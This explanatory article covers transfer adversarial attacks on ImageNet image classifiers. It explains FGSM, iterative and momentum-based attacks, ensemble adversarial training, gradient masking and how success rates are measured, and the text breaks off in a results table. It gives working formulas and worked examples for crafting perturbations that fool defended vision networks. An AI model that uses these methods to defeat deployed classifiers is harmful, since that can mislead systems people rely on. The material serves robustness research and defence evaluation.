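# Transfer attacks on adversarially trained ImageNet networks: momentum, input diversity and translation invariance

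## What is a transfer attack, and how is its success measured?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label for it, such as "dogsled" or "anemone fish". The strongest classifiers of the 2010s were deep neural networks, which compute the label through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. These steps use millions of constants, called weights, which are set by training on labelled photographs. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that someone who knows a network's weights can make it return a wrong label by altering a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. The altered photograph, called an adversarial example, often fools other networks too, including ones with a different design or different training photographs.

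In a transfer attack, the attacker computes an adversarial example on a network whose weights are available, called the surrogate, and uses it against another network, called the target, without inspecting or querying the target.

In 2017 three publicly released classifiers seemed to resist transfer attacks. They had been trained partly on adversarial examples generated using other networks, and the standard attack fooled them on only a few percent of photographs. By 2019 three changes to that attack, together with the use of several surrogates at once, had raised the figure to about 80%. These percentages come from different papers, which used different photographs and did not always calculate success in the same way, so comparing them requires knowing what each one measures.

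### From a photograph to an adversarial example

The networks take images of 299 × 299 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. The input, x, is therefore a list of 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 numbers. The output is 1,000 numbers called logits, one for each possible label, and the network predicts the label with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum.

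The cross-entropy loss, J(x, y), is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label y. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

An attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the photograph to increase the loss that training reduced. To do this, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓJ(x, y), a list of 268,203 numbers that each give the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel value rises. Anyone who has the weights can compute this gradient in one backward pass through the network.

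The change also has to be small. Most papers set a perturbation bound, ε, which is the most that any pixel value may move from its original. The usual choice is ε = 16, about 6% of the range from 0 to 255. The bound doesn't limit how many pixel values change, and in practice nearly all of them do.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

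x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here sign is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one, so every pixel value moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The method is motivated by a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Under the bound, the most damaging change moves each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which shifts the output by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. Because the shift grows with n, small changes to many inputs can add up to a large one. With 268,203 inputs and an average weight size of 0.001, moving each pixel value by one unit shifts the sum by about 268. Real networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that they are close enough to linear for the attack to work, and a single step did fool a wide variety of them.

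Since the network is only roughly linear, a gradient computed at the original photograph becomes less accurate as the pixel values move away from it. Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each one. This is the iterative version, I-FGSM:

x*₀ = x,  x*ₜ₊₁ = x*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(x*ₜ, y))

With T steps of size α = ε/T, no pixel value can change by more than ε. An attack can instead take more or larger steps and clip any change that exceeds ε back to the bound.

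Suppose a pixel has value 120 and gradient +0.0003, with ε = 16 and T = 10, so that α = 1.6. FGSM moves the value to 136, and would do the same if the gradient were +3, because only the sign counts. I-FGSM moves it to 121.6 and then computes a new gradient. If the sign is negative at the fifth and eighth steps and positive at the others, the value climbs to 126.4 after four steps, then goes to 124.8, 126.4, 128.0, 126.4, 128.0 and finally 129.6, a change of 9.6 out of the 16 allowed. If the sign had stayed positive for all ten steps, I-FGSM would have reached 136, like FGSM.

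A pixel value of 250 cannot rise to 266, so the attacker cuts it off at 255. Ordinary image files store whole numbers, so 129.6 has to be rounded to 130. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out that several studies skip the rounding and test on fractional values that these files cannot store. They recommend saving the images in a standard format before testing.

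The extra steps make the attack stronger against the surrogate itself. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) computed examples on the network Inception v3 at ε = 16. FGSM fooled it on 72.3% of photographs, and ten-step I-FGSM fooled it on all of them. Against most other networks, however, I-FGSM did worse than FGSM. Both attacks here are untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as a success. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label and is much harder to transfer between networks.

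### What the attacker can reach

Both recipes need the network's weights, and an attacker who has them has white-box access. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) defines this access broadly, as knowledge of the architecture, the training data, the weights and even the random numbers used in training.

An attacker without the weights faces a black box, and the possible attacks depend on whether the attacker can query it by sending in images and seeing the outputs. If the outputs include confidences, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time and measuring how the confidence changes. Done naively, this takes a query for each of the 268,203 values at every step. If the outputs are only labels, the attacker can use them to train an imitation of the target and attack the imitation. Dong and colleagues considered the number of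 queries impractical on ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs on which these networks were trained. Tramèr and colleagues add that an attacker may have no way to query a classifier inside a larger system, such as a self-driving car.

A transfer attack needs no queries to the target, but in Tramèr and colleagues' definition the attacker still knows the target's architecture and training procedure. In their experiments, the surrogates were also trained on the same images as the target, which they acknowledge makes the attacker slightly stronger than the definition allows.

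*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested a transfer attack on Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service whose model, training data and set of labels the researchers did not know. They computed 100 targeted examples on a single network, VGG-16, and judged that the service gave 57% of them labels unrelated to the photograph. The changes were large, though, averaging about 23.6 units per pixel value (as a root mean square). Under a limit of ε = 16, that average cannot exceed 16.

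Transfer is possible because different networks have similar decision boundaries. A network's decision boundary is the edge of the region of images it labels correctly. Liu and colleagues started from one photograph of an anemone fish and moved away from it in two directions, one along VGG-16's gradient and one at random, and recorded where each of five networks stopped giving the right label. The five boundaries nearly coincided, and all of them were much closer to the photograph along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. Yet the five networks' gradients were almost at right angles to one another, so each network had a different steepest route to its boundary. The experiment covers one plane through one photograph, and the researchers offer it as only a partial explanation.

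If transfer depends on how similar the two networks are, a defended network can do well against transferred examples just because it differs from the surrogate. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) makes this argument and shows how much weak tests can overstate robustness. The PixelDefend defence kept 75% accuracy on small images at ε = 8 in its original evaluation, but stronger attacks reduced this to below 10%.

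### The seven networks

Most of the experiments from 2017 to 2019 use the same seven publicly available networks. Four are normally trained, meaning on clean photographs only: ResNet-152, Inception-ResNet v2, Inception v4 and Inception v3. The tables shorten these names to Res-152, IncRes-v2, Inc-v4 and Inc-v3. The other three, Inc-v3ens3, Inc-v3ens4 and IncRes-v2ens, are the defended networks. They share the designs of Inception v3 and Inception-ResNet v2, but Tramèr and colleagues trained them by ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples computed on other, fixed networks to the training data. The attacker typically uses one or more of the normally trained networks as surrogates and a defended network as the target.

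### Error rates and success rates

Tramèr and colleagues report an error rate, the share of all adversarial images that the target mislabels, which includes images it would have mislabeled without an attack. Their IncRes-v2ens mislabels 20.2% of clean photographs, so the attacks did not cause most of its 27.0% error rate under the worst of 20 transferred attacks.

Papers on attacks usually first exclude photographs that the networks already misclassify. Liu and colleagues saw little point in attacking such photographs, so they kept 100 that all five of their networks labelled correctly. They reported the target's remaining accuracy, so their 13% corresponds to a success rate of 87%. Dong and colleagues kept 1,000 photographs that all seven of their networks labelled correctly, and reported the success rate, which is the share of these images that the target mislabels after the attack. It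 is calculated in the same way as the error rate, but only on the selected photographs.

A rough conversion is possible. Write c for the clean error rate and E for the error rate under attack, and assume that every photograph the network got wrong before the attack stays wrong after it. The success rate on the remaining photographs is then

s = (E − c) / (1 − c)

The true s is slightly higher if some photographs that the network initially misclassified are classified correctly under attack. The table shows the success rates that the formula gives for the figures of Tramèr and colleagues, alongside those that Dong and colleagues measured for plain FGSM with Inception v4 as the surrogate. Tramèr and colleagues also included Inception v4 among their surrogates, and found FGSM to be the strongest of their transferred attacks.

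| Target | Clean error, Tramèr and colleagues | Worst error under transferred attacks | Success rate by the formula | FGSM success rate, Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inc-v3ens3 | 23.6% | 34.0% | 13.6% | 13.7% |
| Inc-v3ens4 | 24.2% | 33.4% | 12.1% | 11.9% |
| IncRes-v2ens | 20.2% | 27.0% | 8.5% | 6.2% |

The two papers' figures of 27.0% and 6.2% nearly agree once converted to the same measure, so they don't show that the attack became four times weaker. The comparison is only approximate, because one column gives the worst of 20 attacks and the other gives a single attack on photographs that are easy for all seven networks.

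Success rates from different papers aren't directly comparable either. FGSM is a good check because ε is its only setting. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) tests it at ε = 15 on 5,000 photographs that all seven networks label correctly. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2019) tests it at ε = 16 on 1,000 images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences, and doesn't mention filtering for correct labels. The surrogate is Inception v3 in all the results below.

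| Target | Xie and colleagues, ε = 15 | Dong and colleagues (2017), ε = 16 | Dong and colleagues (2019), ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inc-v3ens3 | 8.0% | 11.3% | 15.6% |
| Inc-v3ens4 | 7.5% | 10.9% | 14.7% |
| IncRes-v2ens | 3.6% | 4.8% | 7.0% |

The same attack on the same target scores anywhere from 8.0% to 15.6%. The one-unit difference in ε probably explains less than a point of this, because transfer success rises roughly in proportion to ε, and chance in a sample of 1,000 photographs adds about a point either way. The missing filter is a likely cause of the higher figures in the last column. IncRes-v2ens misclassified 2.1% of the clean images in the competition's first round, which the organisers had deliberately made easy. That is close to the 2.2-point gap between its 4.8% and 7.0% scores, though the two sets of competition images may not be the same. A gain of three or four points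 from one paper to the next may therefore not reflect a better attack, and comparisons are safest within a single paper's table.

Other measures are still in use. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines a "fooling rate" that counts only the examples that already fool the surrogate. This favours attacks that often fail on the surrogate. FGSM on Inception v3 fools its own surrogate on 72.3% of photographs and Inception v4 on 28.2%, so its fooling rate on Inception v4 could be as high as 39%. I-FGSM fools the surrogate every time, so its figure would stay the same.

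Papers from 2026 still differ on how to treat images that the target misclassifies without any attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) counts only images that the target classified correctly before the attack, whereas *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) divides by the whole dataset. Wang and colleagues also divide by the whole dataset, and their results suggest that this can hide how little an attack adds. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, FGSM, I-FGSM and a version of I-FGSM with momentum (a running sum of past gradients) scored 32.8%, 17.7% and 37.4% against Inception v3, and 40.0%, 39.7% and 40.6% against an adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained network probably mislabels close to 40% of these images with no attack, with the three attacks adding almost nothing, even though the scores make it look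 easier to attack than Inception v3.

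## Why did ensemble adversarial training seem to stop transferred attacks?

The three defended networks came from an attempt to fix an earlier defence. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied adversarial training to Inception v3 on ImageNet, where previous work had used only small datasets. The resulting network withstood one-step attacks almost perfectly, and they had some reason to think it would also withstand transferred attacks.

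### Training on one-step examples

Adversarial training mixes adversarial examples into the training images and gives each one the correct label of its original photograph. An iterative attack needs a backward pass for every step, so Kurakin and colleagues made their examples with a single step. For each batch of 32 photographs, they computed adversarial versions of 16 using the current network, replaced the 16 originals with them and updated the weights on the mixed batch. Each adversarial image counted 0.3 times as much as a clean one. They also drew a new bound ε between 0 and 16 for every image, because a network trained at one fixed ε resisted only attacks at that ε. Small values were more likely, and half of the images got an ε of about 5 or less.

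They didn't use FGSM for this. When they tried it, the network labelled FGSM examples at ε = 16 more accurately than clean photographs, 87.0% against 76.6%. FGSM computes its change from the correct label, so the change carries information about that label, and a network can learn to pick it up. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. To avoid it they used an attack that never sees the correct label and instead steps towards y_LL, the label the network considers least likely:

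x* = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y_LL))

After training on examples from the single-step least-likely method (Step-LL), the network classified 73.9% of Step-LL examples correctly at ε = 16, compared with 29.5% for a normally trained Inception v3. It lost only 0.8 points of accuracy on clean photographs. Against the iterated version of the same attack, its accuracy was 1.5%. Training on iterative examples brought no benefit in these experiments.

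That left the defence useless against an attacker with the weights. Kurakin and colleagues thought it might still work against an attacker without them, because iterative examples transferred badly. Of the FGSM examples that fooled the Inception v3 they were computed on, 56% also fooled a second copy trained separately, compared with 46% for I-FGSM and 13% for the iterated least-likely attack. The researchers concluded that this poor transfer gave "indirect robustness" against black-box attacks. But all the networks in that experiment were normally trained, so the claim about the adversarially trained network was an inference.

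### A low training loss without a robust network

Tramèr and colleagues, a group that included Kurakin and Goodfellow, showed that the inference was wrong and traced the trouble to the training objective. Adversarial training looks for weights θ that make the following quantity small on average over the training photographs:

max J_θ(x*, y), over all x* within ε of x

One-step training replaces this maximum with the loss at a single point. With FGSM as the attack, that is

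J_θ(x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ_θ(x, y)), y)

The weights now affect both the loss and the direction of the step, so training can lower the loss at the one-step point in two ways. It can make the network resist every change within the bound, as intended, or it can reshape the loss around each photograph so that the gradient points in a harmless direction. In the second case, the loss at the one-step point is close to zero even though it is very high at other points within the bound. Tramèr and colleagues call this outcome a degenerate minimum and compare it to reward hacking, where a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer didn't want.

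An invented example with one pixel value shows how this can happen. Changing the value by t units gives a loss of 1 + 0.05t − 0.15·sin(t). The loss rises with t over long distances, reaching 1.84 at t = 16. At the original photograph (t = 0), however, the slope is 0.05 − 0.15 = −0.10, so FGSM lowers the value by 16 units, which reduces the loss from 1 to 0.16. The attack has made the photograph easier to classify, and if training uses only this point, the network appears to resist the attack.

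The general name for this is gradient masking. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes it as breaking the attacker's optimiser without substantially moving the decision boundary. Since the boundary stays roughly where it was, an attacker can compute an adversarial example on another network whose gradients are still useful and transfer it to the defended one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found that defences relying on a kind of gradient masking appear to defeat iterative attacks too, and that attackers can get around them.

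To check whether this had happened to the network of Kurakin and colleagues, Tramèr and colleagues compared the losses that Step-LL and a strong iterative attack reached on the same 1,000 images. Step-LL reached 19% of the iterative attack's loss on a normally trained Inception v3 and 7% on the adversarially trained one. For Inception-ResNet v2, the ratio fell from 17% to 8%. These ratios are upper limits, because the true maximum loss within the bound may be higher than the iterative attack found.

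They also measured the angle between the one-step and multi-step changes. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, dropped from 0.13 to 0.02 for Inception v3 after adversarial training. The average gradient grew from 0.10 to 0.17, so the training had not simply flattened the loss near the photographs and left no slope to follow.

Later researchers have watched this failure happen during training, and call it catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images, with FGSM examples at ε = 8, and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and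 a multi-step attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Pan also moved the weights in a straight line from their running average, which had stayed robust, to the collapsed weights. Most of the robustness disappeared along this path, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level throughout, which explains why training doesn't correct the fault.

### Two ways around the masked gradient

If the gradient is misleading only very close to the photograph, an attacker can move away before computing it. Tramèr and colleagues turned this into an attack that still needs only one gradient. It first moves every pixel value up or down by α at random, and then takes a gradient step with what is left of the bound:

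x′ = x + α · sign(random noise)

x* = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓJ(x′, y))

With α = ε/2 = 8, each pixel value ends up 16 units from its original, or back where it started if the two moves cancel. In the one-pixel example, the random move leads to t = 8 or t = −8. The slope is positive at both points, so the second step moves to t = 16, where the loss is 1.84, or back to t = 0, where it is 1. Both losses are far above the 0.16 that FGSM reached.

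Although the random step uses up part of the bound, it made the attack stronger on every network tested. The adversarially trained Inception v3 mislabelled 22.0% of clean images, 26.6% under plain Step-LL, and 64.8% when the random step came first. Two gradient steps with no random step gave 58.3%, so on this network a random direction was a better start than the gradient. On the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2, two gradient steps were the stronger attack, with an error of 41.6% compared with 37.5% for the random step followed by Step-LL.

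An attacker without the weights can avoid the masked gradient by using another network's gradient. Step-LL examples computed on a normally trained Inception v4 gave the adversarially trained Inception v3 an error of 36.3%, ten points more than the direct attack using its own weights. The worst of a larger set of transferred attacks gave 40.8%. A transferred attack that beats a direct one is a warning sign, because an attacker who has the weights can also use transferred examples and so should never do worse. Tramèr and colleagues advise testing every defence with both direct and transferred attacks.

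Examples computed on the adversarially trained networks were weak against every network. Inception v4 mislabelled 39.2% of the examples from the normal Inception v3 and 31.1% of those from the adversarially trained one. If training had only made the network robust to Step-LL examples, examples computed on it should still have fooled other networks at the usual rate.

The random step does little to help a transfer attack, though. Tramèr and colleagues found that it lowered the target's error rate in most pairings of surrogate and target, for example from 36.3% to 31.4% when they attacked the adversarially trained Inception v3 from Inception v4. The step helps an attacker who has access to a network's weights get around gradient masking, and a normally trained surrogate has much less masking to get around.

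Training on examples with a random start did not fix the problem when Tramèr and colleagues tried it on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The network got over 90% accuracy on the attack it had trained on but 18.0% under a 20-step attack. However, *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, credits work from 2020 with showing that random starts can prevent catastrophic overfitting. Tramèr and colleagues add that the sizes of the random step and the gradient step have to be tuned for this to work.

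### Borrowing examples from fixed networks

Tramèr and colleagues tried another repair, computing some of the training examples on networks that the training can't change. In ensemble adversarial training, the researchers first freeze the weights of one or more trained networks. For each batch, they randomly pick either one of the frozen networks or the network in training as the source. They replace half of the photographs in the batch with Step-LL examples computed on that source, then update the network in training on the mixed batch. Curving the loss surface around the photographs doesn't help against examples from a frozen network, because their direction depends only on the frozen weights.

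The final numbers in the names Inc-v3ens3 and Inc-v3ens4 count the networks that supplied adversarial examples, including the network being trained. A third of Inc-v3ens3's adversarial examples therefore came from the network itself, as did a quarter of Inc-v3ens4's. Tramèr and colleagues tested the three networks with adversarial examples from hold-out networks, which had supplied none during training.

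| Defended network | Frozen networks used in training | Hold-out networks used in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Inc-v3ens3 | Inception v3, ResNet v2-50 | Inception v4, ResNet v1-50, ResNet v2-101 |
| Inc-v3ens4 | Inception v3, ResNet v2-50, Inception-ResNet v2 | Inception v4, ResNet v1-50, ResNet v2-101 |
| IncRes-v2ens | Inception v3, Inception-ResNet v2 | Inception v4, ResNet v1-50, ResNet v2-101 |

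The frozen networks always included an Inception v3. Later papers often used Inception v3 as the surrogate against these same targets, so their attacks came from an architecture that the defended networks had been trained against. This may have made the attacks slightly less successful. In the 2017 tests by Dong and colleagues, FGSM examples from Inception v4 fooled Inc-v3ens3 slightly more often than those from Inception v3 did, though the two surrogates also differ in other ways.

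The two Inception v3 models needed about 280 passes through the training data, compared with 187 for Kurakin and colleagues. This was partly because the batch was smaller and partly because the adversarial examples taken from other models were harder.

### How the three networks did

The main test used 10,000 images at ε = 16 and five attacks: Step-LL with and without the random step, FGSM, I-FGSM, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which is I-FGSM from a random starting point. Tramèr and colleagues computed each attack on the three hold-out networks separately and on all three together. This gave 20 transferred attacks, and they reported the highest error for each target.

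| Network | Training | Clean error | Direct Step-LL | Worst of 20 transferred attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | clean images | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | single-step adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inc-v3ens3 | ensemble adversarial | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inc-v3ens4 | ensemble adversarial | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | clean images | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
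| Inception-ResNet v2 | single-step adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| IncRes-v2ens | ensemble adversarial | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Transferred attacks added 18.8 points to the error of the single-step Inception v3, about 10 points to each of its two ensemble-trained versions, and only 6.8 points to IncRes-v2ens. Ensemble training therefore improved robustness to these attacks over single-step training. It lowered clean accuracy by at most one or two points for the Inception v3 models and by less for IncRes-v2ens.

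The gain from using more frozen networks is doubtful. Inc-v3ens4, which trained with one more frozen network than Inc-v3ens3, did 0.6 points better on transferred attacks, which could be chance in a sample of this size. It did 13.3 points worse under direct Step-LL because it had trained less on its own examples. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit came from separating the training examples from the network being trained, and little from the variety of sources. In their experiments on digits, adding examples from frozen networks didn't always help. For one simple network without convolutions, the highest error on transferred attacks was 32.5% after single-step training, 38.6% when it also used examples from one frozen network, and 29.8% with three.

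The gradients also became more informative. Step-LL now reached 13% of the iterative attack's loss on Inc-v3ens3, 18% on Inc-v3ens4 and 14% on IncRes-v2ens. The ratio for Inc-v3ens4 was nearly back to the 19% of a normally trained Inception v3. Two gradient steps were again a stronger attack than a random step followed by one gradient step. Some gradient masking may remain in the other two networks, because their error under direct Step-LL is still lower than under the strongest transferred attack.

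Tramèr and colleagues also counted how many separate directions led to a misclassification. For each of 500 correctly classified images, they looked for up to 100 mutually perpendicular changes that followed the network's own gradient and fooled it. The normal Inception v3 had more than 50 such directions for 30% of the images. The single-step version had none for about 80% of images, and 90 or more for most of the rest. Inc-v3ens3 had many for only a small fraction of images. The method looks only along the network's gradient, so it can miss directions that a masked gradient hides, and it probably did so for the single-step network.

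Outside evidence came from a public contest that Google Brain ran in 2017. Teams submitted attacks or defences, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. A defence's score was its average accuracy on the images from all the attacks. In the first development round, IncRes-v2ens came first among 70 defences with 95.3%, ahead of 89.9% for the runner-up and only 2.6 points below its own accuracy on the same images with no attack.

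An average over all entries includes weak attacks, and also targeted attacks, which rarely transfer. Kurakin and colleagues also report that the competition's organisers drew the perturbation bound for each batch of 100 images from 4, 8, 12 and 16, so most images had a smaller bound than in the tests above. In the final round the same network, now entered as a baseline, scored 77.3% and came 56th, and its accuracy against the most effective single attack was 1.9%. That drop doesn't show how well the network resists transfer, because Tramèr and colleagues had published its weights after the first round, and the team that won both attack tracks computed its untargeted examples partly on IncRes-v2ens.

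### What the tests covered

The reported errors are for the worst of 20 attacks, but the 20 were less varied than one might expect. FGSM was the strongest of them and transferred better than the iterative attacks and the random-step attack. Computing an attack on all three hold-out networks together gave no better results than using them one at a time. The reported errors therefore mostly measure resistance to one-step changes computed on another network, which is the kind of change the defended networks had trained on. Tramèr and colleagues got similar results with smaller values of ε and with Inception-ResNet v2 as the surrogate, but those checks used the same kinds of attack.

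The iterative attacks were themselves weak at transferring. They had transferred badly between normally trained networks too, and Kurakin and colleagues had suggested that taking many steps on one surrogate fits the example too closely to that surrogate's weights. An attack that reduced this overfitting would be much stronger than anything in the suite. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that the three networks were not robust to iterative or random-step attacks by someone with their weights, and that the errors were about as high as for the single-step Inception v3, on which the random-step attack had reached 64.8%. They argued that this mattered against an attacker without the weights only if such examples transferred reliably, and the whole case for the defence depended on the fact that in 2017 they did not.

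Tramèr and colleagues also offered a theorem. Informally, if the network withstands the attacks used in training, its error on a future attack is bounded, provided that the future attack is not "much stronger" on average than the training ones. The formal version in Tramèr and colleagues' appendix says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|R̂ − R| ≤ disc + 2·R_N + O(√(ln(1/δ)/N))

R̂ is the network's average loss on the N adversarial examples used in training, and R is its expected loss on examples from the future attack. R_N measures how easily networks of this class can fit random noise. Both R_N and the last term shrink to zero as N grows, which leaves disc, the discrepancy between the training attacks and the future one. Any two networks of the class agree on some fraction of a training attack's images and some fraction of the future attack's images. The discrepancy for that training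 attack is the largest gap between these fractions over all pairs of networks, and disc is the average over the training attacks.

The bound is useful if the discrepancy is small, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is. If the class contains two networks that agree on all of the old images and disagree on all of the new ones, the discrepancy is 1. The bound is then uninformative, because an error rate can't be above 1. Large image classifiers are flexible enough to make this a serious possibility. Tramèr and colleagues didn't estimate the discrepancy for ImageNet. They said that stronger guarantees at that scale seemed out of reach, and relied on experiments. The proof also assumes that the network trains only on examples from the frozen networks, a simplification they describe as easy to remove.

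Kurakin and Goodfellow, who had worked on both defences, wrote in their competition report with colleagues that it isn't sufficient for researchers to test their own defence against a set of attacks they prepared in advance, because a new attack may work in a way they did not anticipate.

In April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues amended their paper's abstract to acknowledge that "more elaborate black-box attacks" could transfer much better and reduce their models' accuracy. They had also written in the 2018 results that their training boosted robustness to "all" attacks from the hold-out networks, and they changed this to "the attacks we transfer".

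Tramèr and colleagues list newer techniques, including momentum, random changes to the input, and an attack from *Skip Connections Matter* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) that gives more weight to the gradient flowing through a network's shortcut connections. The last was the strongest they knew of. They report that it cut the accuracy of IncRes-v2ens to 22% at ε = 16, which is an error of 78%, compared with the 27.0% their own 20 attacks had reached. The two error rates come from different images, but Wu and colleagues used only photographs that all their surrogates labelled correctly, which probably favoured the defence. Tramèr and colleagues maintain that ensemble adversarial training still gives some protection against these newer attacks, but they now consider it superseded by multi-step adversarial training, which other researchers had by then managed to run on ImageNet.

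## How does momentum help an iterative attack transfer?

The case for the three defended networks depended on iterative attacks transferring poorly, which Dong and colleagues measured. When they computed adversarial examples on Inception v3 and tried them on Inception v4, FGSM succeeded on 28.2% of photographs and ten-step I-FGSM on only 22.8%, although I-FGSM had fooled Inception v3 every time. Across four surrogates, each tested against the six other networks, I-FGSM transferred worse than FGSM in 22 of 24 pairings. Inception v3 was the target in both exceptions.

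An attacker therefore had to choose between fooling the surrogate reliably and transferring well. FGSM usually transferred better than I-FGSM, but it fooled the surrogate on only 55% to 73% of photographs, depending on the network, while I-FGSM fooled it on at least 98.6%. Dong and colleagues compared the two failures to underfitting and overfitting in the training of a network. FGSM underfits because the network isn't linear over the full 16 units. I-FGSM overfits because its example can end up at a point that the surrogate misclassifies through a quirk other networks don't share.

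Their remedy was momentum, a technique that Boris Polyak introduced in 1964 to speed up gradient descent. The method follows a running sum of past gradients rather than only the latest one, so small bumps in the loss affect its path less.

### The algorithm line by line

The momentum iterative fast gradient sign method, MI-FGSM, takes T steps of size α = ε/T, like I-FGSM. It starts from the original photograph with an empty running sum, g₀ = 0. Each step has two lines:

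gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(x*ₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(x*ₜ, y)‖₁

x*ₜ₊₁ = x*ₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

To update the sum, the attacker computes the gradient at the current image, as in I-FGSM, and divides it by its L1 norm, the sum of its entries' absolute values. They then multiply the old sum by the decay factor μ and add the scaled gradient. In the second line, the attacker moves every pixel value by α in the direction of the sum's sign. Each step still takes one backward pass, and the only extra storage is a list of 268,203 numbers.

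In ordinary gradient descent, momentum also makes the steps longer when successive gradients agree. This attack uses only the sign of the running sum, so momentum can change the direction in which each pixel value moves but not the distance, which is always α.

Dong and colleagues divide each gradient by its L1 norm because they noticed that gradients at different steps differ greatly in size. One reason is that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the input contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct label. If an attack pushes p from 0.99 to 0.01, that factor grows from 0.01 to 0.99, so a late gradient could be about a hundred times the size of the first. The late gradients would then dominate a plain sum. After the division, the absolute values of each gradient's entries add up to 1, so all steps enter the sum at the same size. They also say that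 any other distance measure would work in place of the L1 norm.

The decay factor μ sets how much weight earlier gradients get. With μ = 0, each step uses only the current gradient, and the method is I-FGSM. With μ = 1, all gradients so far have equal weight. Between these values, older gradients get less weight than newer ones. At μ = 0.5, for example, a gradient from five steps ago has 1/32 the weight of the newest one.

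When μ is above 1, older gradients count for more than newer ones. At μ = 2 with ten steps, the first gradient has 512 times the weight of the last and about half of the total weight. If μ grew without limit, every step would follow the signs of the first gradient, and T steps of ε/T would add up to one step of ε, which is FGSM. MI-FGSM therefore ranges from I-FGSM at μ = 0 to FGSM as μ grows.

### A worked example

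Suppose an image has only two pixel values, and the gradients at three successive steps are (3, 1), (−1, 4) and (2, 2). The step size is 1.6 and μ = 1.

| Step | Gradient | Divided by its L1 norm | Running sum | I-FGSM moves | MI-FGSM moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.75, 0.25) | (+1.6, +1.6) | (+1.6, +1.6) |
| 2 | (−1, 4) | (−0.20, 0.80) | (0.55, 1.05) | (−1.6, +1.6) | (+1.6, +1.6) |
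| 3 | (2, 2) | (0.50, 0.50) | (1.05, 1.55) | (+1.6, +1.6) | (+1.6, +1.6) |
| Total | | | | (+1.6, +4.8) | (+4.8, +4.8) |

At the second step, the gradient for the first pixel value is slightly negative. I-FGSM uses only the sign of the current gradient, so it takes a full step down. MI-FGSM adds the −0.20 to the 0.75 from the first step, gets 0.55, and steps up again. After three steps, I-FGSM has moved this pixel value by +1.6 and MI-FGSM by +4.8.

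An attack with momentum can still change direction. Had the third gradient been (−3, 1), it would have added −0.75 to the first entry, the sum would have dropped to −0.20, and the pixel value would have moved down. Momentum stops a weak opposing gradient from reversing the direction, but not a strong or repeated one. How weak it must be depends on μ. In this example, the second step lowers the pixel value if μ is below about 0.27, because 0.75μ is then smaller than 0.20.

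To see what the division does, suppose the second gradient were a hundred times larger, (−100, 400). If we add the gradients without dividing, the first entry of the sum goes from 3 to −97 to −95, so the pixel value moves up once and down twice and ends at −1.6. With the division, the larger gradient still becomes (−0.20, 0.80), and the pixel value ends at +4.8 as before.

For simplicity, the example gives both attacks the same three gradients. In practice, the attacks would have produced different images after the second step, so their later gradients would differ.

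### Results on normally trained networks

Dong and colleagues tested the method with ε = 16, ten steps and μ = 1. These are the success rates, in percent, for examples computed on Inception v3:

| Target | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inc-v3 (the surrogate itself) | 72.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Inc-v4 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 48.8 |
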